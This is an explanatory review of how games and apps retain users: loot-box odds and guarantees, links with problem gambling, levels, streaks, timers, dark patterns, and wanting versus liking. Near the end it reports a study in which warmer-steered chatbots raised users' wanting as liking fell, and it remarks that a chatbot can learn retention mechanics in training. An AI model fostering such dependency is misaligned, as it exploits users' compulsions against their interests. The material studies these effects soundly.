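Without the guarantee, a player would need 100 draws on average to get the item, which comes to $200 at $2 a draw. The guarantee lowers average spending to about $127 and caps it at $200. Without it, 13% of players would still not have the item after spending $400.

A player who has made 80 draws without success still has only a 1% chance on the next one. But the guarantee is now 20 draws away, so she can expect to need about 18 more. There is an 83% chance that she will have to go to the hundredth. Without the guarantee, she would still need an average of 100 more draws.

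The guarantee can therefore make it sensible to continue even when it wasn't sensible to begin. If the prize is worth $60 to her, she shouldn't set out to buy it at an average cost of $127. At draw 80, however, she can expect to pay about $36 more, and at most $40, so continuing is a good deal regardless of what she has already spent. Her earlier draws have lowered the remaining cost of the prize, so this differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover sway their decision. She may also have made many of those draws for free, and so reached this point without ever deciding to spend.

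A guarantee, unlike purely random rewards, gives the player more reason to continue after each failure, and that reason is strongest just before the prize. Once she wins, the count usually resets and the next prize takes 63 draws on average, so this is a natural time to stop.

Gan describes boxes in *Genshin Impact* that cost $2 and have a 0.6% chance of containing the desired item, with a guarantee after 90 purchases. If the odds stay at 0.6%, 58% of players who keep buying until they get the item will reach the guarantee. Some games raise the odds as the guarantee approaches, so fewer players reach it.

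Gan's model shows how a guarantee can increase a company's profits if people give too much weight to small probabilities, as the model assumes. Without a guarantee, a buyer who foresees how long she might go on will worry too much about the small chance of an enormous bill. The guarantee removes that chance, so the company can charge more for the gamble that remains. With a moderate bias towards small probabilities, boxes with constant odds earned 0.84 times the profit from selling the item at a fixed price, and boxes with a guarantee earned 1.21 times that profit.

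The result reverses for a naive buyer who always believes that the next draw will be her last. She never thinks about the enormous bill, so the seller makes the most money from her by offering constant odds with no guarantee. The guarantee may protect the people most likely to get carried away while attracting more cautious ones. The model fits the industry's move towards guarantees after 2016 but doesn't prove that companies made the move for this reason. Gan notes that players welcomed guarantees as generosity, and companies may simply have wanted the goodwill.

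### Where the money comes from

Amano and Simonov had the complete logs of the puzzle game they studied, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and attracted 2.5 million players. Loot boxes brought in 96% of its revenue. Only 1.5% of players bought 90% of the coins sold for real money. The industry calls such players whales, a term it borrowed from gambling.

The 1.5% is a share of everyone who tried the game, and the median player played only one session. Spending looks less concentrated among people who pay. Ballou and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 1% of spenders on *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* in China provided 26% of the game's revenue there.

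Companies often describe heavy spenders as people who love the game. Amano and Simonov tested this by asking how much of a box's value to players came from its usefulness. Because the contents are random, similar players received different characters. Ordinary players played noticeably more after getting a rare character that would help them win, but heavy spenders with fairly strong collections showed no clear change. Early in the game, one or two boxes raised a player's chance of winning a stage by one percentage point. Late in the game, the same increase took 50 to 60 boxes, yet players kept opening them at about the same rate.

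From such patterns, the researchers estimated that usefulness accounted for almost 90% of the value of loot boxes to ordinary players, while for whales, 97% of the value came from opening the boxes. The 97% figure covers all the value that winning stages doesn't explain, which could include the pleasure of collecting or of the artwork as well as thrill and compulsion.

In the simulations, changing how much the contents varied had little effect on revenue or behaviour, while making the game harder had a much larger effect. If that is right, unpredictability alone may not explain why loot boxes earn so much. The result also limits what we can learn about chatbots from loot boxes, because a chatbot's varying replies share a loot box's randomness but not its price, rarity tiers or guarantee.

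Some players spend heavily while still at school. Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had bought something in a game during the past year. The top tenth of these buyers accounted for 61.4% of the money spent, and each had spent between €400 and €12,000. They did not come from richer families than the other buyers. About 14% of them met the survey's threshold for gaming disorder, compared with 4% of the other buyers. The survey covered all in-game purchases, so it can't show how much of the money went on loot boxes.

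### The link with problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that damages a person's life. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about signs such as chasing losses, borrowing money to bet and feeling guilty afterwards.

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reported a survey of 7,422 gamers in which those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Differences in problem gambling went with about 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending (η² = 0.054), compared with 0.4% for other in-game purchases. The participants had volunteered knowing that the study was about loot boxes, which might have attracted people with strong feelings on the subject. The researchers therefore surveyed another 1,172 gamers who didn't know the aim, and *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) reported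 almost the same figure, 5.1%. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) found a stronger link, 12%, among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18.

Many surveys have found a link between loot boxes and problem gambling. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021) found it in 12 of 13 publications, with an average correlation of 0.27. A meta-analysis by Garea, Drummond and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26, but the two reviews drew on much of the same early research, so they are not independent confirmations. A correlation of this size can exist even if most buyers have no gambling problem. *Loot box engagement*, a review of the field, describes a survey of 3,549 young people in Britain in which 16.9% of loot box buyers were problem gamblers, compared with 3.7% of the whole sample.

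In a recent survey of 1,961 card-game players, Xiao and colleagues found a correlation with problem gambling of 0.31 for loot boxes, 0.19 for virtual card packs and 0.15 for physical packs. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs* (2021), an earlier survey by Zendle, Walasek and colleagues, found no meaningful link for physical packs. Oddly, physical packs have the weakest link even though their contents are the easiest to sell. Xiao and colleagues also cite a study in which the ability to cash out prizes didn't clearly strengthen the link. Resale value may matter much less to the psychology of opening a box than it does in law.

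Petrova reports on a study by Kim and colleagues of 3,709 Canadian adults who played video games and gambled at least monthly. More than half of those who bought loot boxes were at moderate risk or already had a gambling problem, compared with about a fifth of those who didn't. The association between buying loot boxes and gambling problems remained after the researchers accounted for other kinds of gambling. It was stronger than the association for sports betting, and only the one for electronic gambling machines was stronger still.

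The link between loot boxes and poorer mental health is less clear. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the amount spent and distress or low wellbeing. But €100 a month is usually a larger share of a student's income than of a surgeon's. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, a reanalysis of earlier data, found a link when it measured spending relative to disposable income.

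The amount spent is also a poor measure of whether a person feels driven to continue. The Risky Loot Box Index is a better one, because respondents report whether they agree with statements such as "Once I open a Loot Box, I often feel compelled to open another". The Centre for Gambling Research at UBC reports that scores on this index correlated at about 0.5 with the severity of gambling problems in two small samples. Some of this correlation probably comes from overlap between the measures, since another statement on the index describes buying more boxes after a disappointing one, which is close to chasing losses.

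### Which way the link runs

Loot boxes might lead people into gambling by accustoming them to paying for random rewards. People with gambling problems might also buy loot boxes because they already like paying for random rewards. Both could be true. The link between loot boxes and problem gambling could also have little to do with randomness, if problem gamblers overspend on everything in games, or if a trait such as impulsivity draws the same people to loot boxes and gambling.

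General overspending is the easiest explanation to test, but it fits the evidence poorly. It can't easily explain the much weaker link that Zendle and Cairns found for other purchases. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared what players of *Heroes of the Storm* spent before and after the developer removed its loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards, instead of moving their money to other items. This supports the idea that loot boxes particularly attract them, but the result is fragile because one of the analyses lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests.

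Researchers have followed people who don't yet gamble to find out whether loot box use comes before gambling. Brooks and Clark surveyed adults aged 18 to 25 and found that those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have taken up gambling six months later. Spending on non-random items didn't predict this. A Spanish study of adolescents by González-Cabrera and colleagues also found that loot box use predicted later online gambling and symptoms of problem gambling.

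Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, repeated the first of these studies in British Columbia but collected much less data than they had hoped. After they removed probable bots and careless answers, 83 non-gamblers remained, of whom 54 returned six months later. Seven of those 54 had started gambling. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting, but with so few new gamblers the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

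Palmer and colleagues then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with prior expectations, and found moderate support for the link. They took those expectations from Brooks and Clark's results, so the support depends heavily on the earlier study. Loot box spending predicted how much people later spent on gambling, even in the standard analysis, though a few people can strongly affect the result in a group of 54. Some of the people counted as starting to gamble may have been resuming, because 35 of the original 83 non-gamblers had gambled before.

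Even a perfect version of this study could not rule out impulsivity as a cause. Teenagers can buy loot boxes years before they can legally enter a casino, so if impulsivity drew them to both, loot boxes would usually come first without causing the later gambling. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a pre-registered survey of 1,495 buyers, found that risky loot box use was associated with both impulsivity and gambling problems.

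The evidence that loot boxes attract people who already have gambling problems is currently stronger than the evidence that they create new problem gamblers. Companies profit from these people in either case. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly giving some players loot boxes and others a shop with fixed prices, then tracking their gambling for several years. Studios already run A/B tests on how they sell things, but they normally measure retention and revenue, which don't show whether a player has started betting elsewhere.

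## Levels, streaks and timed returns

Unlike loot boxes, many of the mechanics that bring players back involve no luck. A player may know exactly how many points she needs for the next level, or when her virtual wheat will be ripe. Variable-ratio schedules can't explain why such predictable rewards work. Psychologists mostly attribute their effect to unfinished goals and the fear of losing something.

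### Levels with rising costs

In a typical role-playing game, players earn experience points for what they do, and enough points lift their character to the next level, where it gains strength or new abilities. Each level usually takes more points than the last. In the third edition of *Dungeons & Dragons*, a character needs 1,000 points to reach level 2, another 2,000 to reach level 3, another 3,000 for level 4 and another 4,000 for level 5. Linehan, Kirman and Roche (2015), in *Gamification as behavioral psychology*, liken this to schedule leaning, a technique in which a psychologist first rewards a behaviour often and then gradually demands more work for each reward. People who have been rewarded consistently will generally put up with the increase.

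Suppose each level of a video game takes 15% longer than the one before. No single step feels steep, but if level 1 takes ten minutes, level 20 takes 10 × 1.15¹⁹, or about 142 minutes. All twenty levels together take about 17 hours, and the last five account for more than half of that. A player who has just finished level 10 has completed half the levels but put in only a fifth of the time.

In practice, stronger characters usually earn points or gold faster, so the hours required grow more slowly than the costs. Players need this rising income to get far in *Clicker Heroes*, a game about clicking on monsters in which, according to Karlsen's *Exploited or Engaged?*, each new hero costs roughly ten times as much as the last.

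Karlsen also cites an estimate that players of the early *World of Warcraft* needed almost 50 eight-hour days to reach the top level. The studio, Blizzard, later made this much faster but gave players more repetitive work once they reached the top. Karlsen played for about two hours a day over four months, trying without success to earn the right to fly over a new continent.

### Lost power and growing skill

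In *Compulsion loop is withdrawal-driven*, the designer Mandryka (2016) argues that players chase upgrades because they miss a power they used to have. In his method, a game designer lets players get used to an easy, rewarding action, weakens their tools, offers a clear way back to the old level of success, and then repeats the cycle. In *Diablo*, the first monsters die in one blow, but later ones take several until the player finds a weapon that briefly lets them kill in one blow again.

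His most detailed example is the wall breaker, a unit in *Clash of Clans* that blows holes in enemy walls. Players first get wall breakers at town hall level 3. Two can destroy a wall at levels 3 and 4, so players get used to that number. At levels 5 and 6, the walls are too strong for two wall breakers, even with the available upgrades, and the job takes three. An upgrade at level 7 brings the number back down, and by then players want it badly.

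Players can usually get back to where they were by earning an upgrade, but a studio can also sell it to them. In *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*, Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013) describe how players of *SimCity Social* spent energy to collect what their factories and houses produced. The city grew faster than the energy supply, so each level left players with less energy for anything interesting. They could buy more energy or wait longer and longer for it.

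Mandryka compares the drop in power to drug withdrawal, a strong claim to make without an experiment. Ordinary annoyance would also explain his examples, since anyone whose computer slows down wants the old speed back. But if he is right, players should want an upgrade more when they have recently lost the power it restores than when they never had it, which an experiment could test.

On a rival view, levels mainly make a player's growing skill visible, and a tougher monster is like a harder exam. Linehan and colleagues quote the designer Ian Bogost, who called points and levels "mere gestures that provide structure and measure progress". This view fits chess ratings well, because a rating rises only if the player gets better results. But Wang and Sun (2011) point out in *Game Reward Systems* that experience points reflect time and effort more than skill, so the view fits them badly. The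 affection levels in some companion chatbots are even further from measuring skill.

Giving a player a new level-1 character would help show how much she has learned. If she gets through the early game much faster than a beginner, her old level reflected some skill as well as hours played. In most games, levels probably reflect a mix of the two. In *Clash of Clans*, the basic soldiers also become less effective against walls, and Mandryka explains that this pushes players to learn about spells, flying units and mixed armies. The same loss of power can therefore make players want an upgrade or give them a reason to learn a new strategy. He concedes that players who want a challenge will find the loop meaningless if it doesn't give them new strategies to learn.

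### Nearly finished

In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull timed rats along a straight runway and found that they ran faster as they got closer to the food. He called this the goal gradient. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, looked for the same effect in customers of a university café, who got a free coffee after buying ten. On 949 completed cards, the gap between purchases shrank by 20%, or 0.7 days, from the first gap to the last. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, compared with the 29.4 days it would have taken at the customers' initial pace.

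Completed cards leave out everyone who gave up, so the researchers also bought back 73 unfinished ones. They gave another 42 customers cards that earned no free coffee, to check whether people simply buy more coffee as the habit grows. They concluded that habit couldn't explain the acceleration. Customers also slowed down after collecting their free coffee, then sped up again towards the next.

Kivetz and colleagues argue that how quickly customers complete a reward card depends on the share of stamps they still need. If a reward needs r stamps and a customer has n, that share is (r − n) ÷ r. A customer with an empty ten-stamp card still needs 100% of the stamps. With a twelve-stamp card that already has two stamps on it, she still has to buy ten coffees but needs only 83% of the stamps. Customers given the twelve-stamp card finished in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for those given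 the ten-stamp card, according to Columbia Business School.

Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze reported a similar head-start effect at a car wash in *The Endowed Progress Effect* (2006). Customers received either an empty eight-stamp card or a ten-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so they all needed eight more washes to earn a free one. Of those given the empty card, 19% completed it, compared with 34% of those given the card with two stamps.

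The same formula may explain why players needn't be discouraged as levels take longer. A player who is 90% of the way through a level should feel equally close to the end at level 1, with one minute left in the earlier example, and at level 20, with 14 minutes left. Kivetz and colleagues expect this to hold only within a reasonable range, and a player with 90 hours left in a level probably wouldn't feel close to the end. The slowdown after a reward is the lull that Hopson warned designers about. Having several goals at once helps, because a player who has just finished one may be close to finishing another.

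Collections provide many such goals. Wang and Sun report that *World of Warcraft* has more than a thousand achievement titles, and that Blizzard publicly recognised the first player to earn them all. Snee, writing for the University of Iowa, describes experiments that a researcher named Ruan ran with more than 6,000 people. Participants valued a nearly complete loyalty card more than a full one, even though the full card could be exchanged for something free at once. Ruan's explanation is that completing things is a goal in itself. If so, a set of random prizes is especially expensive to collect, because the last prize takes the most boxes to get and is also the one that completes the set.

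### Timers and withering crops

An energy meter limits how much a player can do in one visit. In the Facebook game *FarmVille 2*, players usually run out of water after some minutes, and the supply takes 90 minutes to refill. If the water stops refilling once it is full, a player who returns every 90 minutes can use sixteen refills a day, while one who plays in the morning and evening gets two. Many short visits therefore achieve far more than one long visit. Players can also buy water or earn it by tending their neighbours' farms.

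The waits also get longer. New players have only fast-growing crops, some of which ripen in a minute, but later crops take up to 48 hours. Players can start the game in one sitting, but gradually it becomes something they check before bed and again in the morning. Karlsen thinks the shortage of water limits players' freedom but also benefits them by giving them a break. Making players stop after a few minutes cuts the session short, but it may be a good way to get them to return.

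In the original *FarmVille*, ripe crops withered and lost their value if the player left them too long, most of them within a day. The harvest already gave her a reason to return, and withering added a deadline. Linehan and colleagues classify this as negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes or prevents something unpleasant.

The classic laboratory version is the avoidance schedule devised by the psychologist Murray Sidman. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a rat that must jump a barrier within 20 seconds of its last jump or get a shock. No light or sound warns it that time is running out. Rats learn this readily and keep jumping for a very long time.

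Their persistence puzzled psychologists because a successful jump has no visible reward. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains that, on standard theories of reinforcement, such behaviour should quickly die out. One influential answer is that the rat comes to fear the passing seconds, so each jump brings relief. The rat also can't discover that the danger has gone while it keeps jumping. Similarly, if *FarmVille*'s developers had quietly turned off withering, a player who always harvested on time would never have noticed. A player hunting for gems that no longer drop, by contrast, gets some evidence of the change from every kill that yields nothing.

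Unlike these rats, players can leave. Linehan and colleagues note that designers of game-like apps tend to avoid unpleasant consequences because the easiest way to escape them is to stop using the app. A withered crop also hurts only a player who still cares about her farm. If she returns after a week away, she may find everything dead and have nothing left to protect.

A daily log-in reward is a gift for opening the game, and a small change in its rules can change how much a player loses by missing a day. Suppose a game gives 10 coins on the first day, 20 on the second and so on, up to 70 on the seventh, for a total of 280. A player misses day 5. If the game resumes with the 50-coin reward on day 6, she ends the week with 210 coins, a loss of 70. If it restarts at 10 coins, she ends with 130, a loss of 150.

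Rising payments of this kind seem to increase effort. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports six experiments with 4,493 people, who completed more work when pay increased for consecutive tasks. Standard economic models would predict the most work for the largest payment per task.

### Streaks

A streak is a count of consecutive days or other periods in which a person has done something. In many apps the count itself is the reward. Marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found 101 apps that used streaks, including Snapchat, *Candy Crush Saga*, *Wordle* and the language course Duolingo, according to Scientific American's *Why Keeping a Streak Boosts Your Motivation*.

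The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A learner on day 100 gains one day by doing her lesson but loses a hundred by skipping it. Her reason to continue therefore grows every day, and unlike the customers in the café, who got a coffee, she never reaches a point where she could comfortably stop.

Silverman and Barasch (2022) explain this differently in *On or Off Track*, arguing that people treat keeping the streak as a goal in its own right. They ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 people. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes one in which everyone completed four strength exercises in a row, but the researchers told some of them that the app had failed to log the fourth. Of those with an unbroken log, 66% chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58% of the others. Both groups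 knew they had done the same four exercises, so the difference came from the log.

Loss aversion could also explain the result, since only people with an unbroken log had a streak to lose. The streaks were only four exercises long, so they may be a poor guide to how someone feels about a 500-day streak.

In another of the experiments, participants who had broken a streak of Portuguese questions were less likely to continue if the app drew attention to the break. The effect of a break was stronger when people blamed themselves for it and weaker when they could repair the streak. Almost half were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to maintain or repair a streak. Duolingo uses an algorithm to choose its reminders and also lets learners buy a "streak freeze" with in-app currency to cover a missed day. The freeze helps people who miss a day because they are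 ill, but it has value only because Duolingo chose to display the streak.

### Duties to other players

A player who misses a harvest loses a crop, but missing a raid may spoil the evening for other people. Raids are group expeditions in *World of Warcraft*. The game makes their treasure available again every Wednesday, so teams of players, called guilds, usually meet on set nights each week. A player could escape the timers by quitting, but she would still have to face her friends. Wang and Sun note that pressure from teammates can make a player feel unable to leave.

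In *FarmVille*, players needed help from other players, called neighbours, to make some kinds of progress. Zagal and colleagues quote a man whose mother joined because a friend asked her to. She found it almost impossible to advance with fewer than eight neighbours unless she paid, so she recruited her husband, two of her sisters, her son and her son's fiancée. Soon they were all planning their days around harvests and recruiting friends of their own. Zagal and colleagues call this a social pyramid scheme.

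*SimCity Social* announced a gift from "Betty", a real Facebook friend of one of the researchers. Betty hadn't sent one, and the game had used her name to teach players about gifts.

The evidence on duties is mainly stories like these, so it is hard to say how many people keep playing reluctantly for the sake of others. Many guild members presumably enjoy meeting friends regularly, as people do in choirs and football teams.

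### What makes a pattern dark

Zagal and colleagues were among the first to apply the idea of dark patterns to the rules of games. They sorted the patterns by what players lose.

| What players lose | Examples | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Grinding, or repeating dull tasks to progress; playing at hours the game sets | Can players tell how much time they will need? |
| Money | Paying to skip an obstacle; paying to unlock content already on the disc | Are players likely to regret what they spent? |
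| Social ties | Recruiting friends to progress; messages sent in a friend's name | Do players feel obliged to play? |

Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez-García and Bonales-Daimiel (2026), in *Designing for monetization*, used the same three categories to examine nine of the highest-grossing free-to-play games of 2024.

Zagal and colleagues define a dark pattern as one "used intentionally by a game creator to cause negative experiences for players", against the players' interests and probably without their consent. They arrived at this wording by considering difficult cases. *PainStation* gives electric shocks to players who know to expect them. The horror game *Eternal Darkness* deceives players for their own entertainment by displaying a false message that their saved file is gone. More surprisingly, they exclude gambling because gamblers have presumably made an informed decision, though this is doubtful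 for someone who opens a loot box without knowing the odds.

The definition is hard to use because it requires intent. A designer who adds a timer presumably wants people to come back, and few designers set out to make players miserable. Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020), in *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, object that the definition depends on what designers and players think, while the examples treat features such as grinding as dark in themselves. They also criticize Zagal and colleagues for never stating their ethical theory, offering no data on what players consider unfair, and criticizing mostly casual games. They would keep the questions about transparency and regret and drop the label.

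The complaint about bias is only partly fair, because the examples include *World of Warcraft*, *Call of Duty* and *Battlefield 3*. The first objection is harder to answer, because Zagal and colleagues accept that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. The same timer could therefore be dark for a beginner and harmless for an expert.

Karlsen puts more weight on context and consequences. Grinding in *World of Warcraft* is mixed with exploration, stories and socializing, which makes it less tedious than clicking on crops. But Karlsen argues that this mixture, combined with hourly, daily and weekly appointments, may contribute to compulsive play. On this view, the more enjoyable game could be the more harmful one. Karlsen admits that it may be impossible to tell which part of a game causes a problem, or whether the game is the cause at all.

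It seems best to judge whether a pattern is harmful by its effects, and how much to blame its makers by their intent. Intent is especially hard to establish at studios that rely on A/B tests. Karlsen quotes a Zynga executive who called the firm "an analytics company masquerading as a games company". If a team keeps whichever timer retains players best, it can create a bad experience that nobody intended. A chatbot can also learn such a mechanic in training without anyone intending it.

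### A streak the learner is glad of

Suppose a woman has studied Spanish for 200 days in a row and is glad of her streak. The designers added it to bring her back each day, and she knows this and wants to come back. The streak isn't a dark pattern by Zagal and colleagues' definition, because she has consented and it serves her interests. It isn't dark when judged by its effects either, provided she is learning Spanish.

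Streaks can help people learn. In *Streaks to Success?*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60,000 Peruvian schoolchildren to receive messages about their streaks on a maths platform, personalised reminders with encouragement, generic reminders or no messages. Both the streak messages and the personalised reminders increased use of the platform. Among the 1,500 children who took a test at the end, those who had received streak messages did better at maths than those who had received no messages, but not significantly better than those who had received reminders. The streak itself may therefore have added little to the effect of a reminder.

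Suppose that by day 300 the woman is doing the easiest lesson at five to midnight and has learned no new words for a month. Neither the feature nor anyone's intention has changed. She may still be glad of the streak, since people in Silverman and Barasch's experiments got a sense of accomplishment from an unbroken log. But she now loses time and sleep to it and learns nothing from it. Only a test based on effects would detect the difference, and it would have to measure her Spanish as well as her satisfaction.

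Her neighbour may have the same streak and be learning a lot, so judging the feature requires knowing how many users are like each of them. The company could count only lessons with new material, which would make a streak more likely to reflect learning. That might also reduce the number of people who open the app each day, and a team that judged the change by daily active users would probably reverse it.

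## Telling compulsion from enjoyment

You can't distinguish a learner who loves her Spanish lessons from one who dreads losing her streak by looking at a chart of daily use, because both open the app every evening. To tell them apart, an observer could ask whether the learners want the lessons more than they like them, whether they have lost control, whether they regret the time on reflection, or whether the designer believed the learners would have more fun. These four tests often give different results for the same person.

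### Wanting without liking

Wanting is the pull towards a thing, and liking is the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that separated them. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in key reward areas of the brain never chose to eat. But the rats still showed the usual signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they did not seem to enjoy it more.

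Parkinson's disease provides similar evidence in people. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave and take far more of their dopamine medication than their doctors prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

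Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug, so they want it more without liking it more. The theory doesn't require liking to fall, though critics often assume it does. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. A person can therefore enjoy something they do compulsively.

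The theory originally covered only drugs. Robinson and Berridge now think some people develop the same overreaction to gambling, food or sex. They also report that rats are more attracted to a signal that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food, which is another reason to suspect that unpredictable rewards contribute to compulsion.

Wanting is hard to measure because people don't always know what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

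### Loss of control, regret and the designer's belief

Doctors mostly look for loss of control and damage to a person's life. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criteria for gaming disorder in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences, typically for twelve months. The DSM-5, an American manual, requires at least five of nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, one of which is lying about how much one plays, and neither list includes a number of hours.

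People with impaired control can still sometimes resist their urges. Robinson and Berridge describe a "motivational compulsion", an urge that people can resist many times but rarely every time. Suppose someone has 50 urges a day to open an app and has a 98% chance of resisting each one. The chance of resisting all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so she will give in at least once on most days even though she resists nearly every urge.

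The regret test is whether people are glad, on reflection, that they spent the time. Hopson's test for reward schedules is about the designer's belief.

A hard case for all four is a woman who opens a thriller at ten in the evening, meaning to read one chapter, and finishes it at dawn. She probably liked it as much as she wanted it, although by four in the morning she may have been skimming to find out who did it. She lost control of her evening and worked badly the next day, but one bad night isn't a disorder. She regretted it that morning, but a month later she was recommending the book to everyone she knew. The novelist ended every chapter on a cliffhanger and sincerely believed that readers would enjoy it.

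If she does this three nights a week for a year and loses her job, Hopson's test still gives the same result, because the novelist's belief hasn't changed. The ICD-11 criteria would give a different result if they applied to books.

Wanting without liking can also be harmless. Someone might be reading the eleventh volume of a fantasy series that has bored her since the seventh because she wants to know how it ends, but she sleeps well and could stop if she had something better to do. Of the four tests, the one for loss of control and impairment over several months best separates harmless cases like this from compulsion.

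### Play time and well-being

A usage chart would be more useful for telling compulsion from enjoyment if long hours of play generally made people unhappy. Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, which followed 38,935 adult players of seven games, including *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, *Apex Legends* and *Gran Turismo Sport*. Publishers supplied six weeks of logged play, so the researchers didn't have to rely on players' memories. The players reported their mood and life satisfaction up to three times, about two weeks apart.

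The main analysis tested whether individual players felt better or worse than usual after a fortnight of playing more than usual. An extra hour a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point life satisfaction scale (−0.15 to 0.09). The researchers estimated that the average player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood. People who usually played more were not reliably happier or unhappier than those who played less.

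Players' reasons for playing mattered more to their life satisfaction than the hours they played. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of playing for its own sake predicted a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction. Feeling pressured to play predicted a 0.11-point fall, but this could have been due to chance.

Other studies of logged play also found that hours matter little. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, found a small positive link between playtime and well-being in two games. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, followed 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo Switch games. Hours played didn't predict well-being over any period from an hour to a year, but how valuable players judged their gaming time to be did predict it. This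 gives some support to asking people to reflect on their play, although a depressed person may judge all their pastimes harshly.

These results are good evidence that an hour of gaming isn't harmful in itself. They give little support to limits based only on hours, at least for adults. They don't show whether China was right to limit young people to an hour a day, because Vuorre and colleagues didn't study children.

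Games could still harm some players even if the average effect is close to zero. Suppose an extra hour a day lowered life satisfaction by a full point for 3% of players and had no effect on the rest. The average effect would be −0.03, almost exactly what the study found. Loot boxes could similarly do serious harm to people with gambling problems without affecting the average player. Only 0.1% to 3% of the people invited to the study took part, depending on the game, and those who dropped out tended to have lower life satisfaction and to feel more pressure to play. The study may therefore have missed the people most likely to play compulsively.

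Hours of play also combine the effects of every mechanic in a game into one number. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* describes earlier interviews with players of games whose designs pushed them to spend. The players reported problems with money, emotions, school or work, sleep and relationships. Some of these problems came from long, unpleasant grinds that players could have paid to skip. Interviews can't establish how common such problems are, but they can reveal harms that are hard to see in an average.

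### A chatbot tuned to seek a relationship

Chatbots allow a more direct test of wanting and liking, because researchers can adjust a chatbot's personality without changing the rest of the product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model. The study used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot more likely to joke, express emotion, claim human experiences and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal.

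The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults a chatbot at one of five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All measures except health use a scale from 0 to 100.

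| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change in the gap |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for both, faster for warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell for both, faster for warm versions |
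| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Measured only at the start and end |

People tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones. Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Yet sadness at the end of the week grew, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a separation between wanting and liking.

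Warmth had its strongest effects at around +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 other language models, and the median one released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at +0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth.

For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. The difference was about one in 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and people who had political conversations with a cold one. These figures imply that around a fifth of people with cold chatbots also showed the pattern, so it is a weak warning sign by itself.

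The pattern is also a rough guide to compulsion. It depends only on whether each person's ratings trended up or down, so some people probably qualified through very small changes. It would miss anyone like the drinkers whose liking stayed high while their wanting grew. Being sad that something is over isn't quite the same as feeling driven to do it, and people are often sad at the end of a holiday. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot.

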